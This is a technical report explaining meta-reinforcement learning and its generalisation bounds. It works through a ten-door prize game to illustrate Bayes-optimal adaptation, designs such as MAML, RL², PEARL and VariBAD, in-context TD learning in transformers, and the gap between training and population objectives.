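# Generalisation in meta-reinforcement learning: learning to adapt across a distribution of decision problems, and bounding performance in new ones

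## Background: decision problems, distributions of them, and learning to adapt

Meta-reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to learn. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent acts in an environment, receives rewards, and learns by trial and error to earn more of them. This often takes a very large number of trials, and the learned behaviour may be of little use in a different environment. Meta-reinforcement learning trains the agent in many related environments, so that it needs only a little experience to do well in a new one of the same kind.

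*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) illustrates the idea with a robot chef. Kitchens differ in their layout, including where the pots and spices are kept. Learning from scratch in a customer's kitchen would be slow and perhaps dangerous. Meta-reinforcement learning would instead train the robot in many kitchens, in simulation or under supervision, until it was good at learning its way around a new one. Meta-training needs more data than ordinary training, and because it fits a learning procedure to the training kitchens, the procedure may do worse in different kinds of kitchens.

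A buyer would want some assurance that the robot will work well in a kitchen it has never entered. Generalisation bounds provide this kind of assurance mathematically, by limiting how far average performance in new environments can fall below average performance in the training environments, given assumptions about where both sets of environments come from.

### A single decision problem

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step, the agent is in some state and picks an action. It then receives a reward and moves to a next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The episode ends after a fixed number of steps, called the horizon $H$, and a new one can start.

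A small game will serve as the running example. A prize lies behind one of ten doors, each equally likely. An episode allows ten openings, one after another, and finding the prize earns 1. Each door swings shut again, so the agent can waste an opening on a door that it has already tried. Once it has the prize there is nothing more to earn. With the prize in a given place, the game is an MDP with these parts:

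| Part | Symbol | In the ten-door game |
|---|---|---|
| States | $\mathcal{S}$ | "searching" and "found" |
| Actions | $\mathcal{A}$ | open door 1, open door 2, and so on to door 10 |
| Transitions | $T(s' \mid s, a)$ | opening the prize door leads from "searching" to "found"; nothing else changes the state |
| Initial states | $\rho(s)$ | always "searching" |
| Rewards | $r(s, a)$ | 1 for opening the prize door while searching, otherwise 0 |
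| Horizon | $H$ | 10 |

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ assigns a probability to each action in each state. Running it for one episode produces a trajectory $\tau$, the record of states, actions and rewards from the first step to the last. The probability of a trajectory is a product with one factor for the start and two for every step:

$$P(\tau \mid M, \pi) = \rho(s_1)\prod_{h=1}^{H} \pi(a_h \mid s_h)\, T(s_{h+1} \mid s_h, a_h).$$

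Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, gives the same formula but numbers the steps from 0 to $H$, for a total of $H+1$ steps. In this report, $H$ is the number of steps. Suppose the prize is behind door 4 and the policy picks a door at random each time. The probability that the trajectory begins with doors 2, 7 and 4 is $1/10 \times 1/10 \times 1/10 = 1/1000$. Under a policy that always opens door 1, that probability is zero. The data an agent sees therefore depend on its policy as well as on the MDP.

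The return of a trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards, $G(\tau) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \gamma^{h-1} r_h$. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a prize at the third opening would be worth 0.81. The ten-door game uses $\gamma = 1$, so its return is 1 or 0. The goal of reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return. In a single known MDP, such as the ten-door game with the prize known to be behind door 4, the agent needs no memory of the past because the current state and step number contain everything relevant to its choice.

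### A distribution of problems, and why the agent needs its history

In meta-reinforcement learning, each MDP is a task, and tasks are drawn from a task distribution $p(M)$. In the ten-door game, the prize's location defines the task, and each of the ten locations has probability 1/10. Beck and colleagues note that tasks usually share the same states and actions but differ in rewards, transitions or initial states.

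Richer distributions vary several of these together. In ColorGrid, a test problem from *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent moves over a grid of coloured cells and has to find and stay on the one with the highest reward. Both the layout of the cells and the reward function can change. Training on more layouts or more reward functions improved results on new tasks, but only a diverse mixture of both closed the gap between training and test performance.

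The tasks an agent meets after training may also follow a different distribution, the target distribution. *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2021) studies the extreme case, in which a test task has probability zero under the training distribution.

In all these settings, the agent does not know which task it faces. *RL for Latent MDPs* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2021) formalises this as a latent MDP, in which one of several MDPs is picked at random at the start of an episode and the agent acts in it without being told which. The current state is no longer enough for good decisions, because earlier observations carry information about the hidden task. In the ten-door game, for example, the state "searching" looks the same whichever doors the agent has tried. The table gives the expected return of four policies, first in an ordinary episode and then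 in a variant where the agent plays a second episode with the prize in the same place but can open only one door.

| Policy | First episode, ten openings | Second episode, one opening |
|---|---|---|
| The same door every time | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| A random door every time | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Doors 1 to 10 in order, by step number | 1 | 0.10 |
| An untried door each time; later, the door that had the prize | 1 | 1 |

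The random policy misses with probability $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$, and no other policy that depends only on the state does better. Kwon and colleagues state that, for $M$ equally likely tasks, the best memoryless policy earns at least $1/M$ of the reward that the best history-dependent policy earns. This holds because an agent can always play the best policy for whichever task offers the most reward, and it faces that task with probability $1/M$. The policy that repeats one door earns exactly $1/M$ of the best history-dependent policy's reward.

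The third row shows that the example does not always require memory. *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs* (2024) distinguishes policies that use the whole history from policies that have a fixed rule for each step. In a single episode with ten openings, fixed rules are enough to find the prize, so the agent only has to count steps. Remembering the history helps only when the agent can use what it has seen, as in the shortened second episode.

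Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, ran an experiment much like the doors. Their agent sees a picture of a garment and guesses its label until it is right, with a penalty of 1 for each wrong guess. They trained it with DQN, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. On a new picture, the trained agent either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong guess at every step. Two altered versions, one that guessed at random after a first mistake and one that worked by elimination, had the same training returns as the original but did better on new pictures.

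Elimination is the Bayes-optimal policy in that problem, meaning the history-dependent policy with the highest expected return when the task comes from a known distribution. The agent can follow it by keeping a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible task. After every step, it multiplies each probability by the likelihood of the latest observation under that task, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. In the ten-door game, the belief starts at 1/10 for every door. After one empty door it is 0 for that door and 1/9 for each of the others, and after nine empty doors it is 1 for the last. The random policy's Bayes regret is its shortfall from the Bayes-optimal return, which is 0.35 in the first episode.

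Ghosh and colleagues prove that a Bayes-optimal policy can be suboptimal in every individual task. Suppose the agent could open only one door, but could first give up 0.1 of reward to read a note that names the right one. An agent that knew its task would never read the note, but averaged over the ten tasks, reading it yields a reward of 0.9 and guessing yields 0.1.

Histories also take a lot of memory and computation to handle. Before the tenth opening of the game, there are $10^9$ possible sequences of empty doors, and a table with an action for every possible history would have more than 1.1 billion entries. The belief is more compact because it depends only on the set of doors already tried, and there are 1,023 such sets with a door still left to try. Most problems are harder. In the worst case, finding the exact optimum for a latent MDP is PSPACE-hard, so no efficient method is known,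 and storing a history-dependent policy takes exponentially large space. *Horizon-Free and Variance-Dependent Reinforcement Learning for Latent Markov Decision Processes* (2022) therefore measures success within a policy class chosen beforehand.

### From a policy to a rule that produces policies

Ordinary reinforcement learning would treat each prize location as a new problem. An agent trained with the prize behind door 4 learns to open door 4, and it must train again when the prize moves.

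Another approach is to train one policy for many tasks. In multi-task reinforcement learning, as Beck and colleagues define it, the agent receives a description of its current task. If the description is the number of the prize door, the policy has little left to do. If it is an arbitrary label, the policy must learn the label's meaning during training, and it has no basis for acting on a label that did not appear there. Without any description, a single memoryless policy for the ten doors can achieve at most 0.65.

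Meta-reinforcement learning produces an adaptation rule $f_\theta$ instead. The rule takes the context $D$, the agent's experience so far in the current task, and returns the task parameter $\phi = f_\theta(D)$, which fixes the policy for that task. The meta-parameter $\theta$ is the same for all tasks. In the inner loop of training, the rule adapts to one sampled task over one or more episodes. In the outer loop, a learning algorithm changes $\theta$ so that the adapted policies get more reward across the $n$ training tasks. Some rules adapt by gradient steps and others by updating the memory of a neural network. For the ten doors, a good rule is to try untried doors and remember the results, which doesn't depend on any particular door.

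Designers must also choose which returns to count. If an agent has $K$ episodes in a new task, they can sum the returns of all $K$, or treat the early episodes as free exploration and count only the returns of the later ones. Beck and colleagues point out that free exploration makes risk-taking more attractive in the early episodes.

The same scheme now extends to large language models. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) trains a model on games such as Minesweeper and Blackjack and tests it on others, including Mastermind and Maze. The learned rule maps the whole history to the next action, and the model adapts through the text in its context. Because the test games are absent from training, the target distribution differs from the training distribution.

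### Tools for reasoning from a sample of tasks

Anyone who trains on $n$ tasks sees only a sample of the task distribution. Suppose someone fixes a policy, runs it once in each of $n$ independently drawn tasks, and averages the returns. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far this average strays from the expected return. If every return lies between 0 and $B$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

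$$\left|\,\text{average return} - \text{expected return}\,\right| \le B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For the ten doors, $B = 1$. With 100 tasks and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 0.136. The margin shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so reducing it to 0.01 at the same confidence takes 18,445 tasks. When the rewards at each step lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 1$, $B$ can be as large as $H$, so longer episodes can widen the margin.

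A statement of this form is a high-probability bound, where the probability is over the random draw of the sample. As Seldin (2025) stresses in *Machine Learning*, the expected return is a fixed number, while the sample average varies. With $\delta = 0.05$, at most one sample in twenty would violate the bound in the long run. The bound applies to the expected return across tasks, not to the return in any one task. For example, a policy that always opens door 4 has an expected return of 0.1 because it always succeeds in one task and always fails in the other nine.

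The inequality requires independent samples. If that same policy runs 100 times with the prize in one place, its average is exactly 0 or exactly 1, so the 100 episodes count as a single task. Treating them as 100 independent samples would give a margin that is too small.

The policy must also be fixed before the sample is drawn. Suppose an agent trains on one task, finds the prize behind door 7 and adopts the policy "always open door 7". Its training return is 1, but its expected return on a new task is 0.1. Seldin compares this to choosing among archers by one trial shot each, since among enough poor archers somebody will hit the bullseye. For a finite list of candidates, the usual fix, shown in Alquier's *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021), is to require the bound to hold for all of them at once. With ten candidates, $\delta$ shrinks to $\delta/10$, and the margin for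 100 tasks grows from 0.136 to 0.173.

Other bounds replace the count of candidates with a measure of how far two distributions differ. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is, for finitely many outcomes,

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

Let $Q$ be the uniform distribution of the prize over all ten doors, and $P$ the uniform distribution over doors 1 to 5. Each of doors 1 to 5 is twice as likely under $P$ as under $Q$, so $D(P\,\|\,Q) = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The reverse divergence, $D(Q\,\|\,P)$, is infinite because doors 6 to 10 are possible under $Q$ but have probability zero under $P$. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) explains the asymmetry with a die. A run of even throws can never prove that the die lands only on even numbers, but one odd throw disproves it. A theorem with a KL term may therefore give a useful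 number with the distributions in one order and no useful number in the other.

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is symmetric and never exceeds 1. For the five-door distribution $P$ and the ten-door distribution $Q$ it is 0.5, since the event "the prize is behind doors 6 to 10" has probability 0 under $P$ and 0.5 under $Q$. When returns lie between 0 and 1, a fixed policy's expected return changes by at most the total variation between the two distributions. A policy that tries only doors 1 to 5, in order, reaches this limit, with an expected return of 1 under $P$ and 0.5 under $Q$. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most $\sqrt{D(P\,\|\,Q)/2}$, which is 0.59 here.

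Mutual information is the average drop in uncertainty about one random quantity after seeing another. It equals the KL divergence between their joint distribution and the distribution they would have if they were independent. Opening a single door reveals 0.33 nats (units of information under the natural logarithm) about the place of the prize, out of a total of $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. The same measure applies to an adaptation rule and its training tasks. A rule written before any tasks are drawn shares no information with them, while a rule that has memorised the prize door of its only training task shares all 2.30 nats.

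## How an adaptation rule is learned and applied

An adaptation rule can carry different things over from its training tasks, such as a good starting point for further learning, a way of using memory, or a model of how tasks vary. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2025) sorts the field by whether there is a distribution of tasks and by how much experience the agent gets in each one. The designs below are for agents that train on many tasks and have only a few episodes to adapt to a new one.

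| Design | Meta-parameter θ, fixed after training | Task parameter φ | When φ changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | Starting weights of the policy | Weights after adaptation | After a batch of episodes |
| RL² | Weights of a recurrent network | The network's memory | At every step |
| In-context learning | Weights of a transformer | What the transformer computes from the stored history | At every step |
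| PEARL | Weights of an inference network and a policy | One guess at the hidden task | At the start of each episode |
| VariBAD | Weights of an inference network and a policy | A belief about the hidden task | At every step |

### The ideal: the Bayes-optimal policy

Rimon, Tamar and Adler (2022), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks*, illustrate Bayes-optimal behaviour with a navigation task. A goal lies somewhere on a half-circle, with every position equally likely. The agent can move anywhere in the plane but detects the goal only when it is nearby. A Bayes-optimal agent searches along the arc until it finds the goal, and from then on goes straight to it.

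Suppose the half-circle has radius 1 and the agent starts each episode at the centre. An agent that knew the goal's position would walk a distance of about 1. The searching agent walks to one end of the arc and then along it, covering about $1 + \pi/2 \approx 2.6$ on average. In every later episode it walks about 1, like the informed agent. No policy can beat the informed agent, so the extra 1.6 in the first episode comes from not knowing the task.

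The Bayes-adaptive MDP makes this precise. It enlarges the state $s$ to a pair $(s, b)$, where $b$ is the agent's belief about which task it faces. The reward for an action is the average over the tasks that the belief still allows,

$$r^+(s, b, a) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim b}\left[r_M(s, a)\right],$$

and after each step the belief changes by Bayes' rule. The best policy in this enlarged MDP is the Bayes-optimal policy for the original problem. It needs no other memory, because the belief contains everything useful in the history. It also explores only as far as exploring pays. If the agent on the half-circle could walk only 1.5 units in total, it would have no use for a plan to search the whole arc, and would do best to check a short stretch.

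Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, give three reasons why this policy can rarely be computed. Designers usually don't know which quantities distinguish the tasks, the exact belief is often too hard to calculate, and planning over all possible beliefs is harder still. The designs in the table avoid these calculations by training on sampled tasks, and they approximate this policy to different degrees.

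### Gradient adaptation from a learned starting point

Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) keeps an ordinary learning algorithm, the policy gradient, and learns only where it should start. During training, the agent enters task $i$ with the starting policy $\pi_\theta$ and collects a batch of experience $D_i$. From this batch it estimates the return $\hat{J}$ and takes a step of size $\alpha$ uphill. This is the inner update:

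$$\phi_i = \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta \hat{J}(D_i, \pi_\theta).$$

The agent then collects a second batch $D_i'$ with the adapted policy $\pi_{\phi_i}$. The outer update moves the starting point so that the adapted policies do better:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_i \hat{J}(D_i', \pi_{\phi_i}).$$

Because $\phi_i$ depends on $\theta$, the outer gradient has to pass through the inner step. If the first batch is held fixed, the chain rule gives

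$$\nabla_\theta \hat{J}(D_i', \pi_{\phi_i}) = \left(I + \alpha \nabla^2_\theta \hat{J}(D_i, \pi_\theta)\right)\nabla_{\phi_i} \hat{J}(D_i', \pi_{\phi_i}).$$

Some versions of MAML drop the second-derivative term to save computation. Holding the first batch fixed is another simplification, since the starting policy determines what that batch contains. Beck and colleagues explain that implementations often leave out the terms that account for this. The omission biases the gradient estimate, because the starting policy gets no credit for collecting informative data. Including the terms removes the bias but often makes the estimate too noisy to be worthwhile.

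In a new task, the agent performs only the inner update. It collects experience with $\pi_\theta$, takes one or more gradient steps and acts with the resulting policy. It can keep learning as long as it collects experience, even in a task unlike any from training, with the same convergence guarantees as an ordinary policy-gradient method. Those guarantees are weak because the method converges at best to a local optimum, and a single step based on a noisy estimate can make the policy worse.

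The larger problem is speed, as a version of the ten-door game shows. Each episode is one opening, the agent gets ten episodes, and only the last counts. The policy has one adjustable weight per door, and after nine episodes the agent takes one plain policy-gradient step, in which each opening counts in proportion to its reward. If every door starts out equally likely, the agent finds the prize in the first nine episodes with probability $1 - 0.9^9 \approx 0.61$, and a large enough step then makes it return to that door. If all nine openings miss, every reward is zero, so the gradient is zero and the agent guesses at random again. Its overall chance of success is about 0.65.

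No other starting point does better under this rule, so more training tasks would not help. A common refinement subtracts a baseline from each reward, so that a miss makes the agent less likely to choose that door again. This raises the chance of success to 0.71, but the agent can still reopen doors that have already missed, because its policy stays the same through the first nine episodes. An agent that ruled out each door after a miss would succeed every time.

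Beck and colleagues report that with few training tasks, or little data in each, it can be better not to learn how to adapt. The designer instead skips the inner step during training, trains a single policy on all the tasks, and fine-tunes it only when there is a new task.

### A memory that adapts while the weights stay fixed

RL², short for "fast reinforcement learning via slow reinforcement learning", does not build a learning algorithm into the inner loop. It uses a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. At each step $t$ the network reads the current state and the latest action and reward, updates its memory, and picks an action:

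$$\phi_t = f_\theta(\phi_{t-1}, s_t, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t, \phi_t).$$

The memory carries over from one episode to the next and resets only when the task changes. Training therefore treats all $K$ episodes in a task as one long episode of $KH$ steps, and uses an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(M)}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{KH} \gamma^{t-1} r_t\right].$$

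In a new task, the network's weights stay fixed and only its memory changes. For the ten doors, a well-trained network would store which doors it has tried, because using that information increases its reward in training. The network can react after a single step. In an example from Beck and colleagues, a robot chef works near a hot stove. A policy-gradient learner may touch the stove several times before its gradient estimate is good enough to stop it, while a network with memory can learn never to touch a hot surface twice.

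RL² optimises the same objective that defines the Bayes-optimal policy, and the agent's history contains all the information needed to compute the belief. Theoretical and experimental studies have both found that meta-trained agents act Bayes-optimally in bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. Longer tasks are harder because an agent gains from exploring only if it can use what it finds, and it can learn to use a discovery only after exploring has produced one. Early in training it can do neither, so it may need a very large number of trials to learn either skill.

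The other weakness is that the design does not ensure that memory updates improve the policy in tasks outside the training distribution. If the robot chef never saw a stove in training, its memory network is unlikely to learn to use one, while a gradient learner still could with enough data. Some systems therefore fine-tune a memory-based agent by policy gradient in the new task.

In-context reinforcement learning usually replaces the recurrent network with a transformer, which takes the history itself as input. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) traces the algorithms that led to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, a large transformer of this type. Beck and colleagues note that training it stably required a curriculum (a planned order of tasks) and distillation (training one network to copy another). Attention over long histories also requires a lot of computation,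 so many systems keep only the most recent steps.

The usual sign of in-context learning is that performance improves as the history grows, although the weights are frozen. On tasks from the training distribution, this may be because the network contains a general learning procedure, or because it recognises which familiar task it is in. In the ten doors example, the two are equivalent. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Chandra and Zhang, 2025) cites a test that distinguishes them, using new bandit problems whose best options were the opposite of those in training. Performance still rose with the length of the history. That network had learned by imitating recorded runs of a learning algorithm, a method covered in the later discussion of fixed datasets.

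### Inferring a hidden task variable

Other methods represent the belief explicitly. They assume that a short vector $z$ captures what distinguishes one task from another, such as the position of the goal on the half-circle. They train a network to infer $z$ from experience and a policy that acts on the result. If the designer has a description of each training task, the network can learn to predict it. PEARL and VariBAD don't need such descriptions.

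PEARL stands for probabilistic embeddings for actor-critic reinforcement learning. Its inference network turns each observed transition into a normal distribution over $z$, and the product of these distributions is the belief:

$$q_\theta(z \mid D) \propto \prod_{(s,a,r,s') \in D} \mathcal{N}\left(z;\, \mu_\theta(s,a,r,s'),\, \sigma^2_\theta(s,a,r,s')\right).$$

The order of the transitions does not matter, which suits an MDP, and training can reuse old data. However, multiplying 25 normal distributions of equal width gives one five times narrower, even if all 25 came from the same transition. In the ten-door game, opening an empty door a second time gives no new information and should leave the belief unchanged, but the product narrows it anyway.

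In a new task, PEARL draws one value of $z$ from its belief at the start of each episode, acts as if that were the true task, and updates the belief afterwards. This is called posterior sampling. On the half-circle, the agent walks to one point on the arc in each episode and tries another point in the next episode if the goal is not there. If it can detect the goal from a distance of 0.1, each visit rules out a length of about 0.2. The arc is 3.14 long, so ruling out all of it takes at least 16 episodes, whereas a Bayes-optimal agent could do it in one long walk. In the ten-door game, even with an exact belief, the agent would open the same door for an entire episode. Over ten episodes of ten openings, its expected return is 5.5, compared with 10 for elimination.

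VariBAD, or variational Bayes-adaptive deep reinforcement learning, avoids this waste by giving the policy the whole belief. Zintgraf and colleagues train three networks. An encoder reads the history $D_t$ up to step $t$ and outputs the mean and variance of a belief $q_\theta(z \mid D_t)$. A decoder takes a value of $z$ and predicts the states and rewards of the entire trial $\tau$, including steps still to come. The policy takes the current state and the belief. The encoder and decoder learn by maximising

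$$\mathrm{ELBO}_t = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q_\theta(z \mid D_t)}\left[\log p_\theta(\tau \mid z)\right] - D\left(q_\theta(z \mid D_t)\,\|\,q_\theta(z \mid D_{t-1})\right).$$

The first term is high when the belief allows good predictions. The second, a KL divergence, penalises the belief for moving away from its previous value without a matching gain in prediction. The policy learns separately, by ordinary reinforcement learning. In a new task, the encoder updates the belief at each step and the policy acts on it, without the decoder or any gradient steps.

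Zintgraf and colleagues tested this in a small grid with a hidden goal and 15-step episodes, where they could write down the Bayes-optimal policy by hand. From the second episode onwards, the Bayes-optimal agent matched an agent that was given the goal. VariBAD did so from the third, averaged over 20 training runs, and posterior sampling needed six episodes. On simulated robots, VariBAD collected more reward than earlier methods while it was still learning the task. That comparison cannot show how close VariBAD came to Bayes-optimal performance, since nobody can compute the Bayes-optimal policy there.

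Inference fails when the new task differs in a way that $z$ cannot represent. The belief may then settle on the wrong task, and more data may not correct it. Rimon and colleagues try to cover more tasks by also training VariBAD on artificial ones, as a later section discusses. An agent may also learn irrelevant details. For example, if it earns a bonus for reducing its uncertainty, it may study the decorations on a kitchen wall, which help it identify the kitchen but don't help it cook.

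Inference also depends on what the encoder receives. *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer Encoder-Decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Soufi Enayati, Honari and Najjaran, 2025) leaves out the agent's actions and infers the task from states and rewards alone, so that the belief depends less on the current policy. On MetaWorld ML-10, a robot-manipulation benchmark with ten training tasks, the agent adapted faster and generalised better than comparable methods. An encoder can infer much of what a robot did from its successive positions, but in the ten-door game it could not tell which doors were empty, because the record of a failed search would be a row of zeros.

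### What theory proves about learning inside a transformer

Training with rewards never instructs a transformer to run a learning algorithm internally, so researchers have asked why one should appear. The existing proofs concern a simpler problem than control, called policy evaluation. The policy is fixed, and the network has to predict the expected discounted return $v(s)$ from each state. A standard method for this is temporal-difference (TD) learning. After a move from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, it corrects the prediction by

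$$v(s) \leftarrow v(s) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma v(s') - v(s)\right].$$

Earlier work found weights that make each layer of a simplified transformer perform one TD update on the data in its input. Wang and colleagues prove that with these weights the predictions converge to the true values as the number of layers grows. In the ten-door game, if the agent opens doors at random with no limit on openings and $\gamma = 0.9$, successive layers would predict returns of 0.1, 0.181 and 0.247, approaching the true value of 0.526.

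Their other theorem is that the TD weights globally minimise the pretraining loss in the limit of infinitely many layers. This loss is the size of the expected training update, so any weights for which the expected update is zero minimise it. The theorem therefore shows that the TD weights are a possible end point of training, but not that training reaches them or that they are the only end point.

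It also does not give a useful number for a network of ordinary depth. The proof multiplies a prediction error that shrinks like $\gamma^L$, for $L$ layers, by a gradient that may grow like $(L^2 + L)/2$. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and we ignore the other constants, this product is 0.9 for one layer and about 20 for 30 layers. It falls back below 0.9 only at about 77 layers.

The better evidence at realistic depth comes from experiments. Wang and colleagues trained a 30-layer network on 20,000 randomly generated tasks and repeated this 20 times. The learned weights matched the predicted pattern, apart from some noise. They matched it even when training used complete returns instead of TD updates, so the network was not just reproducing the algorithm that trained it.

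The theorems rest on strong assumptions. The network uses linear attention, which leaves out the softmax function that standard transformers use to turn scores into attention weights. All its layers share the same parameters, most of which are fixed at zero. The input lists every state along with its exact transition probabilities, so the network does not have to estimate anything from experience.

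Two papers from 2026 relax some of this. Xie, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought*, keep linear attention but use one sampled trajectory of $m$ steps as the context. A single layer writes out a series of estimates, each one TD update better than the last. With high probability, the error after $k$ updates is at most

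$$C\left[(1 - c)^k \times \text{initial error} + \varepsilon^2\right],$$

where $C$ and $c$ are constants and $\varepsilon^2$ shrinks roughly like $1/m$. More computation reduces only the first term. Beyond a certain point the agent needs more experience, a constraint that returns in the discussion of how fast any agent can adapt. The paper also proves that the required weights minimise a pretraining loss, but for trajectories that all come from one task. That theorem has nothing to bear on generalisation to new tasks.

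In *Beyond Linear Attention*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) study standard softmax attention. They construct weights that make each layer perform a new variant of TD learning, and prove that these weights, too, minimise a pretraining loss. In a test on 300 random tasks, a 15-layer network with the constructed weights predicted better as the context grew. The convergence proof requires the context to include every state, and each state to place more than $(1+\gamma)/2$ of its attention on earlier visits to that same state, which is 95% for $\gamma = 0.9$. With ten equally common states, each represented by a vector with a single 1 and nine 0s, the share is only 23%. Scaling up the vectors can satisfy the attention condition, but then the network learns almost nothing about one state from its experience of another.

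None of these theorems covers the choice of actions. In the ten-door game, they would apply to predicting how well a player does by opening doors at random, but not to learning that an empty door is not worth reopening. So far, only experiments support the claim that a transformer can learn to explore a new task.

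## The objective over sampled tasks and the objective over all tasks

Every design in the previous section chooses its meta-parameter by scoring candidates on the $n$ training tasks, but users of the finished agent care about its performance on a task that may not be among them. The objective over all tasks averages the same quantity as the training score, but over the whole task distribution instead of the $n$ sampled tasks.

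### Two averages of the same return

Let $J(\theta, M)$ be the expected return in task $M$ once the rule with meta-parameter $\theta$ has adapted to it. The expectation covers everything random inside the task, namely the experience the agent happens to collect, the task parameter $\phi$ that results, and the episodes it then plays. In Liu's formulation, the empirical meta-objective is the average over the sampled tasks $M_1, \dots, M_n$, and the population meta-objective is the expectation over a new task from the target distribution $q$:

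$$J_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\theta, M_i), \qquad J_q(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim q}\left[J(\theta, M)\right].$$

When new tasks come from the training distribution $p$, the population meta-objective is $J_p(\theta)$. The agent adapts from scratch under both objectives, so a higher score on the training tasks can only come from the choice of $\theta$, not from extra practice on those tasks.

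We can't observe $J(\theta, M_i)$ exactly, but we can estimate it well by running enough episodes in task $M_i$. Tamar, Soudry and Zisselman (2021), in *Regularization Guarantees Generalization in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning through Algorithmic Stability*, assume a simulator for each training task and unlimited time with it, so only the number of training tasks is limited.

The generalisation gap is the empirical meta-objective minus the population meta-objective. It has two parts:

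$$J_n(\theta) - J_q(\theta) = \left[J_n(\theta) - J_p(\theta)\right] + \left[J_p(\theta) - J_q(\theta)\right].$$

A positive gap means the training return overestimates the return on the target distribution. The first bracket depends on which tasks were sampled, while the second depends only on the two distributions, so adding training tasks does not change it. In the earlier five-door example, with doors 1 to 5 in training and all ten in the target distribution, the rule that tries only doors 1 to 5 has a gap of 0.5, whether it was learned from ten tasks or ten million. If the two distributions are swapped, its expected gap is −0.5.

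### Rules fixed in advance and rules chosen on the sample

If a rule is fixed before the tasks are drawn, the expected value of $J(\theta, M_i)$ is $J_p(\theta)$ for every $i$, so the expected value of $J_n(\theta)$ is also $J_p(\theta)$. Without distribution shift, the gap is therefore zero in expectation, though it may not be zero in a particular sample. For example, the rule "always open door 4" has a population return of 0.1, but with five training tasks, its training return is 0 in 59% of samples and at least 0.2 in the rest.

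Training does not fix the rule in advance. It looks for the meta-parameter $\hat\theta$ with the highest $J_n$. If $\theta^*$ is the best meta-parameter for the population, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[J_n(\hat\theta)\right] \ge \mathbb{E}\left[J_n(\theta^*)\right] = J_p(\theta^*) \ge \mathbb{E}\left[J_p(\hat\theta)\right].$$

The first inequality holds because $\hat\theta$ does at least as well on the sample as any other candidate, and the last because no candidate does better than $\theta^*$ on the population. The expected gap of the learned rule is therefore never negative. It is zero only if both inequalities hold with equality, as when training finds the elimination rule, which earns 1 in every task.

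A version of the game in which the agent may open only one door shows the size of the effect. The candidates are the ten rules "always open door k", for k from 1 to 10, and training picks the door that had the prize most often in five sampled tasks. The expected training return of the chosen rule is 0.36, but every rule has an expected return of 0.10 on a new task. The expected gap is therefore 0.26, even though all ten rules are equally good.

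Bei and Wu (2026), in *The Optimizer's Windfall*, call the excess of $\mathbb{E}[\max_\theta J_n(\theta)]$ over $\max_\theta J_p(\theta)$ the hindsight gain, and study it in a different kind of problem. Their smallest case is a triangle whose corners are split into two groups. A split cuts the edges that run between the groups, which is at most two of the three. If each corner is kept independently with probability 1/2, each edge survives with probability 1/4, so the number of surviving edges a split cuts is multiplied by four to estimate how many it cuts in the full triangle. This estimate is right on average for any split chosen beforehand. When the best split is chosen after seeing which corners survive, the estimate averages 2.5, above the maximum of two. The excess comes from the cases in which exactly two corners survive, because a split can then cut the only remaining edge without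 giving up another.

The hindsight gain cannot rise as the sample grows. The average over $n$ tasks equals the average of the $n$ averages that each leave one task out, and a single rule used for all of these cannot do better overall than the best rule for each. In the one-opening game the gain is 0.90 for one task, 0.45 for two and 0.26 for five. *Distributional Robustness Bounds Generalization Errors* (2022) notes that operations researchers call the gap at the sample optimum the optimizer's curse. They encounter it when a plan based on past data costs more than they estimated.

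### Doors that never appeared in training

Suppose the agent again has ten openings, and training settles on a rule that tries the doors that had prizes in training, one after another. Every training task has its prize behind one of those doors, so the training return is 1. With probability $0.9^n$, a new task has its prize behind a door that had no prize in any of the $n$ training tasks. The rule then fails if it keeps reopening the same doors.

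The probability of failure is 0.59 for $n = 5$, 0.12 for $n = 20$ and 0.015 for $n = 40$. Because the training return is always 1, these figures are also the expected gaps. They are averages over samples, and the gap for a single sample can be very different. With 40 tasks, 86% of samples include all ten doors, and the rule never fails. The other 14% leave out at least one door, and the rule fails in at least a tenth of new tasks, even though the training return is the same.

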